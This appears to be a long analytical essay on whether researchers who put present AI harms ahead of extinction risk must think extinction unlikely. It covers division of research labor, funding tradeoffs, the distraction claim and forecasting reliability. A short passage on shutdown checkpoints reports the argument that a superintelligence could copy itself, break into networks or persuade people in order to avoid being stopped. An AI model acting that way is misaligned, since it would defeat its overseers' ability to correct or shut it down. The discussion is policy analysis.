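The skills of an expert on hiring software explain how she spends her working hours, but not how she votes or gives to charity. Her dollar buys as much safety research as anyone else's. If she also opposes public money for work on extinction, there must be another reason.

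An institution's mandate can determine the priorities of everyone who works there. The staff of an equality agency would put discrimination first whatever they thought about superintelligence, because addressing discrimination is the agency's job. The founders of an independent institute have more freedom to choose their mandate, so a critic may reasonably ask why they chose it. But they may have done so because they knew the subject well or because hardly anyone else was working on it.

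People may also feel they owe something to those whom AI already harms. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, calls ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble shouldn't leave to campaign for safer beaches, even if the campaign would save more people, but she can still think the campaign is important. Such a duty explains a personal priority only if it falls on some people more than others, such as those who built a harmful system or who know its victims. If everyone had to end present harms first, nobody could work on extinction until then, and the duty would support a ranking for society as a whole, though one based on ethics rather than probability.

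### The fifth researcher

A person may also leave a problem alone because enough people are already working on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) showed that similar reasoning can lead someone to work on an idea she thinks is probably wrong. In his example, chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule can either analyze X-ray photographs or guess the structure and build models. They all agree that a chemist is more likely to succeed with the photographs, so they all use them and never find the structure, because only model building would have revealed it.

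A small example shows what went wrong. Suppose exactly one of two approaches is right, A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent. Each person working on the right approach halves the chance of failure, so n people find the answer with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The table shows how much each person adds to the group's chance of success.

| Person joining the approach | Added on A | Added on B |
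|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.350 | 0.150 |
| 2nd | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 3rd | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 4th | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| 5th | 0.022 | 0.009 |

With four people on A and nobody on B, the group has a 65.6 percent chance of finding the answer. A fifth person would raise that chance by about 2 percentage points if she joined A, and by 15 if she joined B. She should therefore join B, even though she thinks A is more than twice as likely to be right.

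An observer who assumed that people work on what they believe would misjudge her belief. If he knew where the others were working and that she wanted the group to succeed, he could infer only that she gave B more than a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6 percent. He couldn't infer even that without knowing where the others were working.

Kitcher's general version gives each approach a return function, p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to more workers. (In the example, k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.) If N people are available, the best number to put on A is

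n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

For five people this gives 3.1, so three should work on A and two on B, which raises the chance of success to about 84 percent. Splitting the group makes most sense when it is large, both approaches respond quickly to effort, and their prospects are fairly close.

The average contribution of people in a field can therefore be a poor guide to what one more person would add. The four people on A contribute an average of about 16 percentage points each, but a fifth would add only 2. *On the Direction of Innovation* describes a similar gap in economic models of research races, where too many people enter a field because part of what a newcomer expects to gain would otherwise go to those already there. One more researcher on extinction may likewise add little to what the field has already achieved.

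Returns do not always diminish from the start. Kitcher also considers approaches that make little progress until enough people have joined. If B needed three people to produce anything, the fifth person would add nothing by joining it alone and should stay with A unless two colleagues came with her. Kitcher therefore thinks it can help science if the head of a laboratory can move a whole team at once. So a skeptic can't show that work on extinction has little marginal value just by pointing out that some people already do it. There may still be too few of them to make much progress, and the next recruits could then add more than the last ones did.

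The AI dispute also differs from Kitcher's case because his approaches A and B are rivals and only one can be right, whereas AI can both discriminate against job applicants today and kill everyone later. The two kinds of AI work also have different goals. Kitcher extends his question to how people are divided between whole fields, where the difficulty of retraining can hinder moves between them, and notes that communities want things besides knowledge. A bias researcher can use his argument about crowding, but she also has to say how valuable each goal is.

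### Working on an idea without accepting it

Kitcher cites the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means doing research to apply or extend it. All scientists could then accept the theory with the best evidence while some of them pursued another.

Kitcher doesn't think this distinction solves the problem by itself. A scientist who cares only about having true beliefs herself has little reason to pursue a theory that is probably false, because it will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Pursuing such a theory becomes reasonable once she wants her whole community to find the truth and considers what her colleagues are doing.

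In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher argues that this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on the theory, which turned out to be broadly right. Du Toit advocated the theory, but a geologist who thought it improbable could still have had good reason to help him.

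The same distinction applies to careers in AI. A safety researcher may think there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and work on the problem because she thinks too few people do, while an ethics researcher may put the chance at 20 percent and leave the work to her. Anyone who inferred their estimates from their jobs would wrongly conclude that the safety researcher thinks extinction is more likely.

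### What draws people into a field

Even selfish researchers can divide the work well. Kitcher imagines scientists who want only to win a prize, which goes to someone chosen at random from those working on the successful approach. If all five people in the example work on A, each has a 13.6 percent chance of winning. Someone working alone on B would have a 15 percent chance, so one of them switches. Nobody else follows, because two people on B would have only an 11 percent chance each. The switch raises the group's chance of finding the answer from 68 to 81 percent.

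Strevens (2003) developed this line of thought in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. Science credits a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others were. He explains this custom as a way of spreading resources across research programs so that society benefits as much as possible, and argues that it works especially well where a second success would add little. He also considered a scheme that rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. In the example, this scheme would move a second person to B and produce the best division.

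These results depend on people knowing what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested that assumption by simulating 500 scientists who chose between two equally rewarding projects, one of which needed more people. They placed the scientists at random on a map and limited how far each could see. A range of about 24 units was enough to see everyone. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, a serious misallocation. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

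Researchers can also misjudge how crowded a field is. Someone who reads about AI extinction every week may overestimate how many people are trying to prevent it, because most of what she reads is news coverage, not research. She could then work on something else because she wrongly thinks enough people are already working on the problem. Her choice of subject may also depend on where she could get a grant, in which case it is better evidence of what funders believe than of what she believes.

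### What AI ethics researchers say

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Three days later, the paper's authors replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had founded.

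In the reply, DAIR (2023) listed harms that the letter had not addressed, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. DAIR wanted rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce. It also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and those traumatized by filtering AI output, to have a say. Someone could support all of this regardless of what they thought about extinction.

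But the authors also made the distraction claim, and wrote that "the focus of our concern should not be imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". They were discussing how governments should regulate AI, so "our concern" presumably means society's, which makes this a social ranking. A division of labor can't explain it, because they weren't offering to leave those minds to someone else. The word "imaginary" also suggests that they thought the danger was remote, but not how remote, because a machine that nobody has built is imaginary even if someone will build it next year.

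In AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, an interview from February 2026, Gebru calls computer vision her specialty and talks about small organizations that build language tools for particular communities, such as Māori speakers in New Zealand. She suggests that they share data and offer customers a single interface. DAIR is building its own computing cluster for a one-time cost of $400,000, to replace cloud services that she says would cost almost $2 million a year. Her expertise and DAIR's mandate could easily explain why she does not study extinction.

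Gebru also thinks other engineers should build specific tools for specific purposes, and she objects to companies' attempts to build one giant model for everything. She says this approach is "never going to be safe" because nobody has properly defined what the model is supposed to do. Her view is about what society should build, and it doesn't rank extinction risk low. Someone who feared extinction could support it too, because if people built only translation tools and tumor detectors, there would be no superintelligent system to control.

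In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Gebru was asked what needs to change in American science. She replied that funding should not depend on corporations or the military. She wants scientific curiosity and people's well-being to guide research instead. This is also a social priority, but it concerns who pays for research and would be compatible with a large public program on extinction risk.

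The linguist Emily Bender, another of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, are much more direct. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. One panelist said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years. Bender joked that she would be too, because she thinks it is "never gonna happen". Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, agreed that human extinction would be bad but called the scenario "made up". When Bender asked her for the most important issues facing humanity, Maréchal named the tech industry's takeover of the US government and the dismantling of liberal democracy, and added that AI extinction was not among them.

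In these cases the critics are largely right. Maréchal accepts that extinction would be terrible but ranks it low because she doesn't expect it. Bender's joke is only about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe a route to extinction that doesn't require it, in which people use AI to create biological or chemical weapons. Someone certain that superintelligence will never exist could still worry about such weapons, though nothing in Bender's joke suggests that she does.

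A division of labor also doesn't easily explain why Hanna objects to the attention that extinction gets. Senator Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI, one of which was about existential risk. Hanna called it unfortunate that people with such concerns were getting attention. If she had merely wanted specialists to handle the subject, one forum out of nine would seem a small share. In their book *The AI Con*, quoted in the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna also tell other people what to work on. They say one would expect people who claim to care about humanity's future to be building political support for cutting carbon emissions.

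A researcher who doesn't work on AI extinction risk can say "this is not my field" or "my institute has a different job." Those are good replies to a critic who infers from her choice of subject that she thinks extinction is unlikely, because she may expect others to do the work. But they don't explain why she would also say that nobody should fund or discuss the risk. For that she needs a reason that applies to society as a whole, such as a low probability of extinction or a belief that the work does no good.

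### People who want both kinds of work

Some people want others to work on extinction risk. A bias researcher who says "I am glad that somebody studies this, but it shouldn't be me" has fully answered the critic. She doesn't need to estimate the probability of extinction, and he has no reason to think she considers it low. Someone can also do both kinds of work, as Häggström does.

The two camps also agree on some measures. The DAIR reply endorsed the pause letter's call for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, and noted that its writers had made the same proposal in 2021. It also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not decide how AI develops, but said that academics should not decide either.

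However, two people can want both kinds of work done and still disagree sharply about how to divide the budget. One may want 99 percent of the money to go to present harms, and the other only 1 percent. Once they propose a division, they are ranking social priorities again, and the critic can ask what that ranking implies about probability, tractability and value.

### How much work is enough?

A skeptic who says that extinction risk is already in good hands may mean only that the right people are working on it, in which case she can consistently want them to have much more money. If she means that they are doing enough, she must have some idea of how much society should spend in total and think that it already spends about that much.

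Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first $1 million removes one millionth of the extinction risk, and each $1 billion spent halves what the next $1 million can do. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people will die, the first $1 million averts 800 deaths in expectation. After $3 billion, another $1 million averts only 100, the same as $1 million spent on the rival cause. From then on she should put extra money into the rival cause, even though she puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

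| Her credence in extinction | Deaths averted by the first $1 million | Spending after which the rival does more good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 100 | $0 |
| 5% | 400 | $2 billion |
| 10% | 800 | $3 billion |
| 20% | 1,600 | $4 billion |
| 40% | 3,200 | $5 billion |

Each time her credence doubles, the amount that society should spend before turning to the rival rises by only $1 billion. Two people with credences of 5 and 40 percent would both prefer the rival if society had already spent $6 billion, and would both prefer work on extinction if it had spent $1 billion. A critic who wanted to change their rankings might do better to examine how much has been spent than to argue about superintelligence. The result also depends on how quickly returns fall. If every $100 million halved the value of the next $1 million, $300 million of spending would be enough to favor the rival at a credence of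 10 percent.

Whether society has spent enough is partly a factual question, but remarks about generous donors are not enough to answer it. Maréchal says effective altruists are pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Reuters reported in 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Both are evidence that the cause has funders, but neither gives a total to compare with the amounts in the table.

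The total would also have to count the right things. Money for an election campaign may help pass a safety law, but it doesn't pay for research. A company may describe making its chatbot polite as safety work, although politeness does little to prevent extinction. A skeptic who counted both in full could conclude that the field was crowded even if the most useful projects had hardly any staff.

Her ranking should also change when other people's spending does. If a large donor left the field, the next $1 million might do more good there than in the rival cause. She would then have to move extinction up her list of social priorities without having learned anything about how dangerous AI is.

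## What does a ranking mean if the causes do not compete for the same resources?

A skeptic may deny that anyone has to choose between preventing extinction and reducing present harms. If more money for one does not mean less for the other, she can want both, and asking which she puts first makes little sense.

Whether she is right depends on where the resources come from. If a town council has $10 million for the year, its budget is zero-sum, so every dollar for a flood wall has to come from something else, such as road repairs. But a flood scare might persuade residents to pay an extra levy, and some of that money might go to the roads. The council might also raise the riverside road, which would keep the water out and give drivers a new surface.

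Concern about AI could similarly increase total spending. Suppose governments and donors spend $100 million a year on AI risks, all of it on present harms, and warnings about extinction raise the total to $150 million. If 20 percent of the larger budget goes to work on extinction, work on present harms gets $120 million, which is $20 million more than before. If 40 percent goes to extinction, work on present harms gets $90 million, which is $10 million less than before.

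Causes can still conflict when the budget grows. If donors took the extra $50 million from bednets, a skeptic who ranks extinction below malaria has reason to complain. Someone also has to divide the $150 million, unless the new donors would have given only to extinction work or not at all.

When two causes don't compete for resources, nobody needs to rank them, so a critic has no ranking from which to infer a credence. But a skeptic who uses this defense also has no low ranking to explain. If extinction work takes nothing from her preferred cause, she should welcome it as long as it does any good. If she still opposes it, her opposition is stronger evidence of her credence than it would be under a fixed budget.

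Let d be the amount that the rival cause loses for each dollar spent on extinction, and suppose she doesn't mind what else the rest of the money would have bought. She should then oppose the spending only if

p × s × e < d × m′

The table gives the resulting limit on her credence, assuming that 8 billion lives are at stake and that a rival averts 100 deaths per $1 million.

| Loss to the rival per $1 spent on extinction | If $1 million removes 1 in a million of the risk | If it removes 1 in 100 million |
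|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1.25% | no limit |
| $0.50 | 0.625% | 62.5% |
| $0.10 | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| $0.01 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |

The limit falls as the causes compete less. A rival who lost nothing would oppose the work only if she thought that extinction was impossible or that the work was useless or harmful.

People on different sides of the dispute deny that the causes compete. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, advises readers to assume that claims to the contrary are generally false. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. He admits that time and money are finite and that people have to choose, but he thinks this is a reason to deal with the risks together, so that specialists don't waste effort.

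### The distraction claim assumes competition

Many skeptics say the opposite, that talk of extinction harms work on present problems. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such statements as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems.
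2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Tech executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who typically played down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took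 the feature offline.

Their main example for legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that Newsom was not preoccupied with extinction. It is weaker evidence that such bills don't take legislative time from current problems, because legislators still had to debate and pass the one he vetoed.

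Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they allow for some tradeoffs. For example, a company worried about present harms might focus on removing bias and toxic language from its training data, which some accounts of existential risk imply would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The second premise depends on the two causes competing. Attention to extinction can distract from present harms only if it, or something it leads to, reduces the attention or resources those harms receive. So a skeptic can't consistently defend her ranking by saying that the causes don't compete and also complain that one distracts from the other.

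She could consistently say that the causes compete for some things and not for others. If a foundation has promised its money to civil rights whatever happens, the causes don't compete for that money, but they still compete for space on a newspaper's front page. She would then be ranking stories for the front page, and the critic could ask why extinction belongs further down.

### Did present harms lose ground?

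The distraction claim is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. Interest in extinction rose sharply in the spring of 2023, so researchers can check what happened to interest in present harms afterwards.

Present harms received considerable attention from policymakers in the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, transparency and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November gave more attention to existential risk. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to it, and the other covered democracy, civil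 rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better places to address present harms.

Google searches mostly suggest that interest in existential risk doesn't displace interest in other AI concerns, though it sometimes may. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 onward, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk increased interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 standard deviations. It reduced interest in copyright by 0.3 and in AI ethics by 0.1. The model covered 14 related topics, people and organizations, and ten of the effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. It accounts for general interest in AI but assumes that nothing else affected both sets of searches, which is hard to believe in such an eventful year.

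Several well-known AI ethics advocates also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. Funding for work on present harms continued too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years and then $1.1 million over two. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect their views before the spring.

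A similar dispute has a longer history in environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and concern about climate change could have drawn attention away from it. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over the past three decades while concern about the climate grew, but it might have fallen faster without that concern.

All of this evidence shares that uncertainty, because nobody can observe a 2023 in which ChatGPT was just as popular and no one mentioned extinction. Present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have otherwise. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the view that talk of extinction crowded them out altogether, but much less against the view that it took a little attention from them.

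### What headlines do to people's concerns

An experiment can provide the missing comparison, at least for individual attitudes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

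Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

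As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

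One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

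Participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, but they couldn't use a ten-point scale to show that one harm is a million times larger than another. They may still have thought everyone's death was far worse than misinformation.

In a news release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi said that public debate about the risks "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" His results support this view for individual concern. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias.

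Legislative time is much closer to a fixed budget. If there was room for only nine of Senator Schumer's forums on AI, the one about existential risk took the place of another subject, even if every senator left it more worried about bias. A foundation with a fixed endowment and a machine-learning engineer choosing a job face similar limits. The experiments also tested only one short reading session. Years of coverage might have a different effect, partly because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, as Richards and colleagues argue in their *Noema* essay. A skeptic can therefore accept every result in the paper and still say that attention to extinction risk takes money, staff or hearings away from present harms, but she would need other evidence to support that claim.

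### A contest over credibility

Some people who want more work on extinction doubt that the complaint is really about resources. Health care and climate change also compete for newspaper space and legislators' time, yet hardly anyone says that talking about health care is wrong because it distracts from climate change.

They suggest that the two sides compete for credibility. If governments act on warnings about extinction, the people who gave the warnings gain respect, and the public takes their other opinions more seriously. People who dismissed the warnings lose respect, and their causes may too. An advocate who expects her opponents to neglect biased algorithms therefore has reason to resist their success, even if it takes no money from her own work. On this account, people call a cause a distraction when its leading supporters are their opponents. In the United States, someone who wants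 more clinics for drug addicts might call a military campaign against drug cartels a distraction, because its supporters tend to oppose her on most other issues.

If this account is right, the distraction claim is better evidence of advocates' alliances than of how likely they think extinction is. An advocate could think extinction fairly likely and still not want a rival group to get credit for preventing it. But the account is a guess about motives, made by the other side of the dispute.

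A simpler explanation, given in one reply, is that people may call a subject a distraction because they don't believe in it. If journalists kept asking a police reformer about officers possessed by demons, she would call the subject a distraction from police corruption. Many skeptics may feel the same way about superintelligence. If so, the critics' inference about them is right, but their use of the word "distraction" is stronger evidence for it than their ranking.

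Both explanations can be true. If the reformer were otherwise allied with the people who believed in demons, she might tactfully say they were right to be angry with the police, then change the subject to corruption. Her alliances would affect her tone but not her disbelief in demons.

Calling a risk a distraction doesn't always imply disbelief in it, however. A phone call can distract a driver even if it brings important news. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, reports the view that stories about superintelligence and existential risk are important but may distract from pressing current issues. One expert said such stories are easy to tell, which doesn't mean they show where the greatest risk lies.

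According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took an intermediate position. The House called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Its committee judged catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones but did not rule them out. The committee stated its view of likelihood directly, so readers don't have to infer it from the warning about distraction.

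To justify withdrawing more attention from AI extinction, a speaker has to think extinction less likely. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares this with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, the editors of *Nature* could reasonably tell people to stop talking about extinction only if they were almost certain it would not happen, and he doubts that they had the expertise for that.

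The risk of a single flight is an odd measure for a technology that the whole world will use for decades, but his point would hold with a stricter or looser figure. It applies only to people who want extinction to get no attention. Someone who wants one forum in nine to be about extinction has not ignored it, and could think the probability is far above 1 in 10 million.

### Work on present harms as protection against extinction

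A skeptic can also argue that separate work on extinction is unnecessary because work on present harms already reduces the risk, just as a town that has raised its riverside road may not need a wall.

Swoboda and colleagues describe what they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only if people build it carelessly, use it recklessly or regulate it badly. We already have good reasons to prevent these failures, since they cause harm today. Preventing them would also prevent extinction, so we have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

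They object that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which failures matter most. Separate research groups could also produce something dangerous by combining results that were harmless on their own, without anyone being obviously reckless. A defender could call this a failure too, such as a failure to coordinate. But if every route to disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty becomes too broad to act on.

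Another version relies on checkpoints for stopping a dangerous system, like those in the *Noema* essay. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly because people could misuse it.)

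Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could copy itself to other machines, break into computer networks or persuade people to help it. Their argument depends on the assumption that it would be better than people at persuasion and planning as well as calculation. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. That is discouraging, though the companies might respond differently to a more obvious danger.

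The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they fail together. If each of four checkpoints stops 90 percent of dangerous systems and they work independently, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous systems gets past all four. If one cause, such as commercial pressure, makes all four fail in the same cases, 1 in 10 gets past them.

On either version, the skeptic must still believe that little risk would be left after people had done the ordinary work. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent without that work, and spending $1 million directly on the problem removes one millionth of whatever risk is left. Direct spending then ranks below the illustrative rival only if the remaining risk is under 1.25 percent, so the ordinary work must remove more than 87.5 percent of the original risk. If the original risk is 50 percent, the ordinary work must remove more than 97.5 percent of it.

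Someone who puts AI's present harms first doesn't have to believe that extinction is unlikely. If she expects governments to neglect those harms, she may also expect the same carelessness to end in catastrophe. To change her mind about priorities, a critic would have to describe how AI could cause extinction even if people fixed the problems she works on.

### Current AI as a contributing factor

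Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They argue that the AI systems people already use can make other catastrophes more likely. An existential risk factor, a term they take from Ord, is a situation that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces our ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the development of worse ones. (They use the wider definition of existential risk, which is not limited to extinction.)

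One route they describe begins with competition between the United States and China. If each fears that the other will take the lead in AI, both may neglect safety precautions, build autonomous weapons and find it harder to cooperate on other issues. Another begins with the power of large companies. When the Australian government proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments that can't regulate such companies today may struggle to make them act safely when the stakes are higher.

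A person who accepts this has a reason to work on present harms that grows stronger as her credence in catastrophe rises. Suppose $1 million spent on present harms averts 100 deaths directly and also removes half as much extinction risk as $1 million spent on extinction itself. With 8 billion lives at stake and the middle value of e, the credence below which she should prefer work on present harms rises from 1.25 to 2.5 percent. If spending on present harms removes nine tenths as much extinction risk, that limit is 12.5 percent. If it removes just as much, there is no limit, and she should prefer work on present harms even if she is certain that AI will otherwise kill everyone. She would then rank extinction low as a separate budget item even though she ranks it high as a problem.

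Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their account as a hypothesis. They trace how one problem could lead to another but don't estimate how much risk each adds, and they leave aside the ways AI might help prevent catastrophes. They also say that some risks from more powerful AI are valid and deserve attention. The benefits would also be uneven, since limiting the power of tech companies might reduce several dangers at once, while an audit of hiring software would probably do little to prevent an arms race.

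### Policies that help in any future

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that people could support whatever they expect from AI. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society so that shocks are less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe. They divide resilience policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
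|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labor markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Direct protection | Early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helps |
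| Spreading access and control | Competition, open release of models, wide use of AI for defense, several regulators instead of one | Might make the system harder to control |

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different beliefs can agree on them. A later article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), gives this hope some support. It brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Kapoor and his coauthors found that they largely agreed on policy priorities despite disagreeing about the long term. Support for whistleblower protection alone therefore doesn't show which of these forecasts a person believes.

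Even "no regret" policies cost money, so a government that can fund only one new program may have to choose between an early warning system and support for local newspapers. Someone also has to choose which questions risk researchers study. Narayanan and Kapoor want more work on how criminals and other hostile users actually use AI, because they think safety researchers focus too much on what models can do. People who fear an AI takeover may want the money spent on controlling advanced systems. A larger budget could remove this conflict by paying for both.

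More money can't resolve the conflict over the fourth group, because a company either releases a model that anyone can download and modify or it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue against restricting access, expect open release to do good if AI remains an ordinary technology, but the same release might make AI harder to control if it becomes superintelligent.

A probability is hard to avoid here. Let q be the chance that AI develops in a way that makes open release harmful, G the benefit of release if it does not, and L the loss if it does. Release is worthwhile on average only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, which means that

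q < G / (G + L)

q must be below 1 percent if the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, and below 0.1 percent if it would be 999 times as large. The limit on q is not quite a limit on the chance of extinction, since a superintelligent system might be harmless and open release might do damage in other ways. But someone who supports release because she expects it to do more good than harm must think the dangerous case is unlikely enough to make up for the size of the loss.

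Narayanan and Kapoor prefer robust policies to this kind of calculation. Such policies remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. By their own description, the fourth group may not be robust. They recommend pursuing it cautiously for now and being ready to change policy if AI starts to develop differently. Governments could reverse some of these policies, for instance by merging regulators they had kept separate. But they could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so they would have to judge the danger before its release.

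## Can someone rank a risk low and decline to give it a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to being asked for q. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they rank catastrophe from AI below inequality and mass surveillance on the assumption that AI is a normal technology, but they give no probability for either the catastrophe or the assumption. They also think governments should not rely on other people's estimates. If nobody has a usable estimate, there is none for a critic to infer from their ranking.

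The year before, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they had argued against using such estimates to justify public policy. They did not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they accepted that private companies might find the forecasts helpful.

### Why they distrust the numbers

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, called a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of past accidents might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which is good enough for selling insurance. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will develop superintelligent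 AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a model, as a poker player does. The 2024 essay accepts this method for only one existential risk, asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

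That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, compared with nearly zero to 1 percent for the forecasters.

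A good record on elections is very weak evidence about whether a forecaster exaggerates remote dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports that probability, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

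### What follows from having no number

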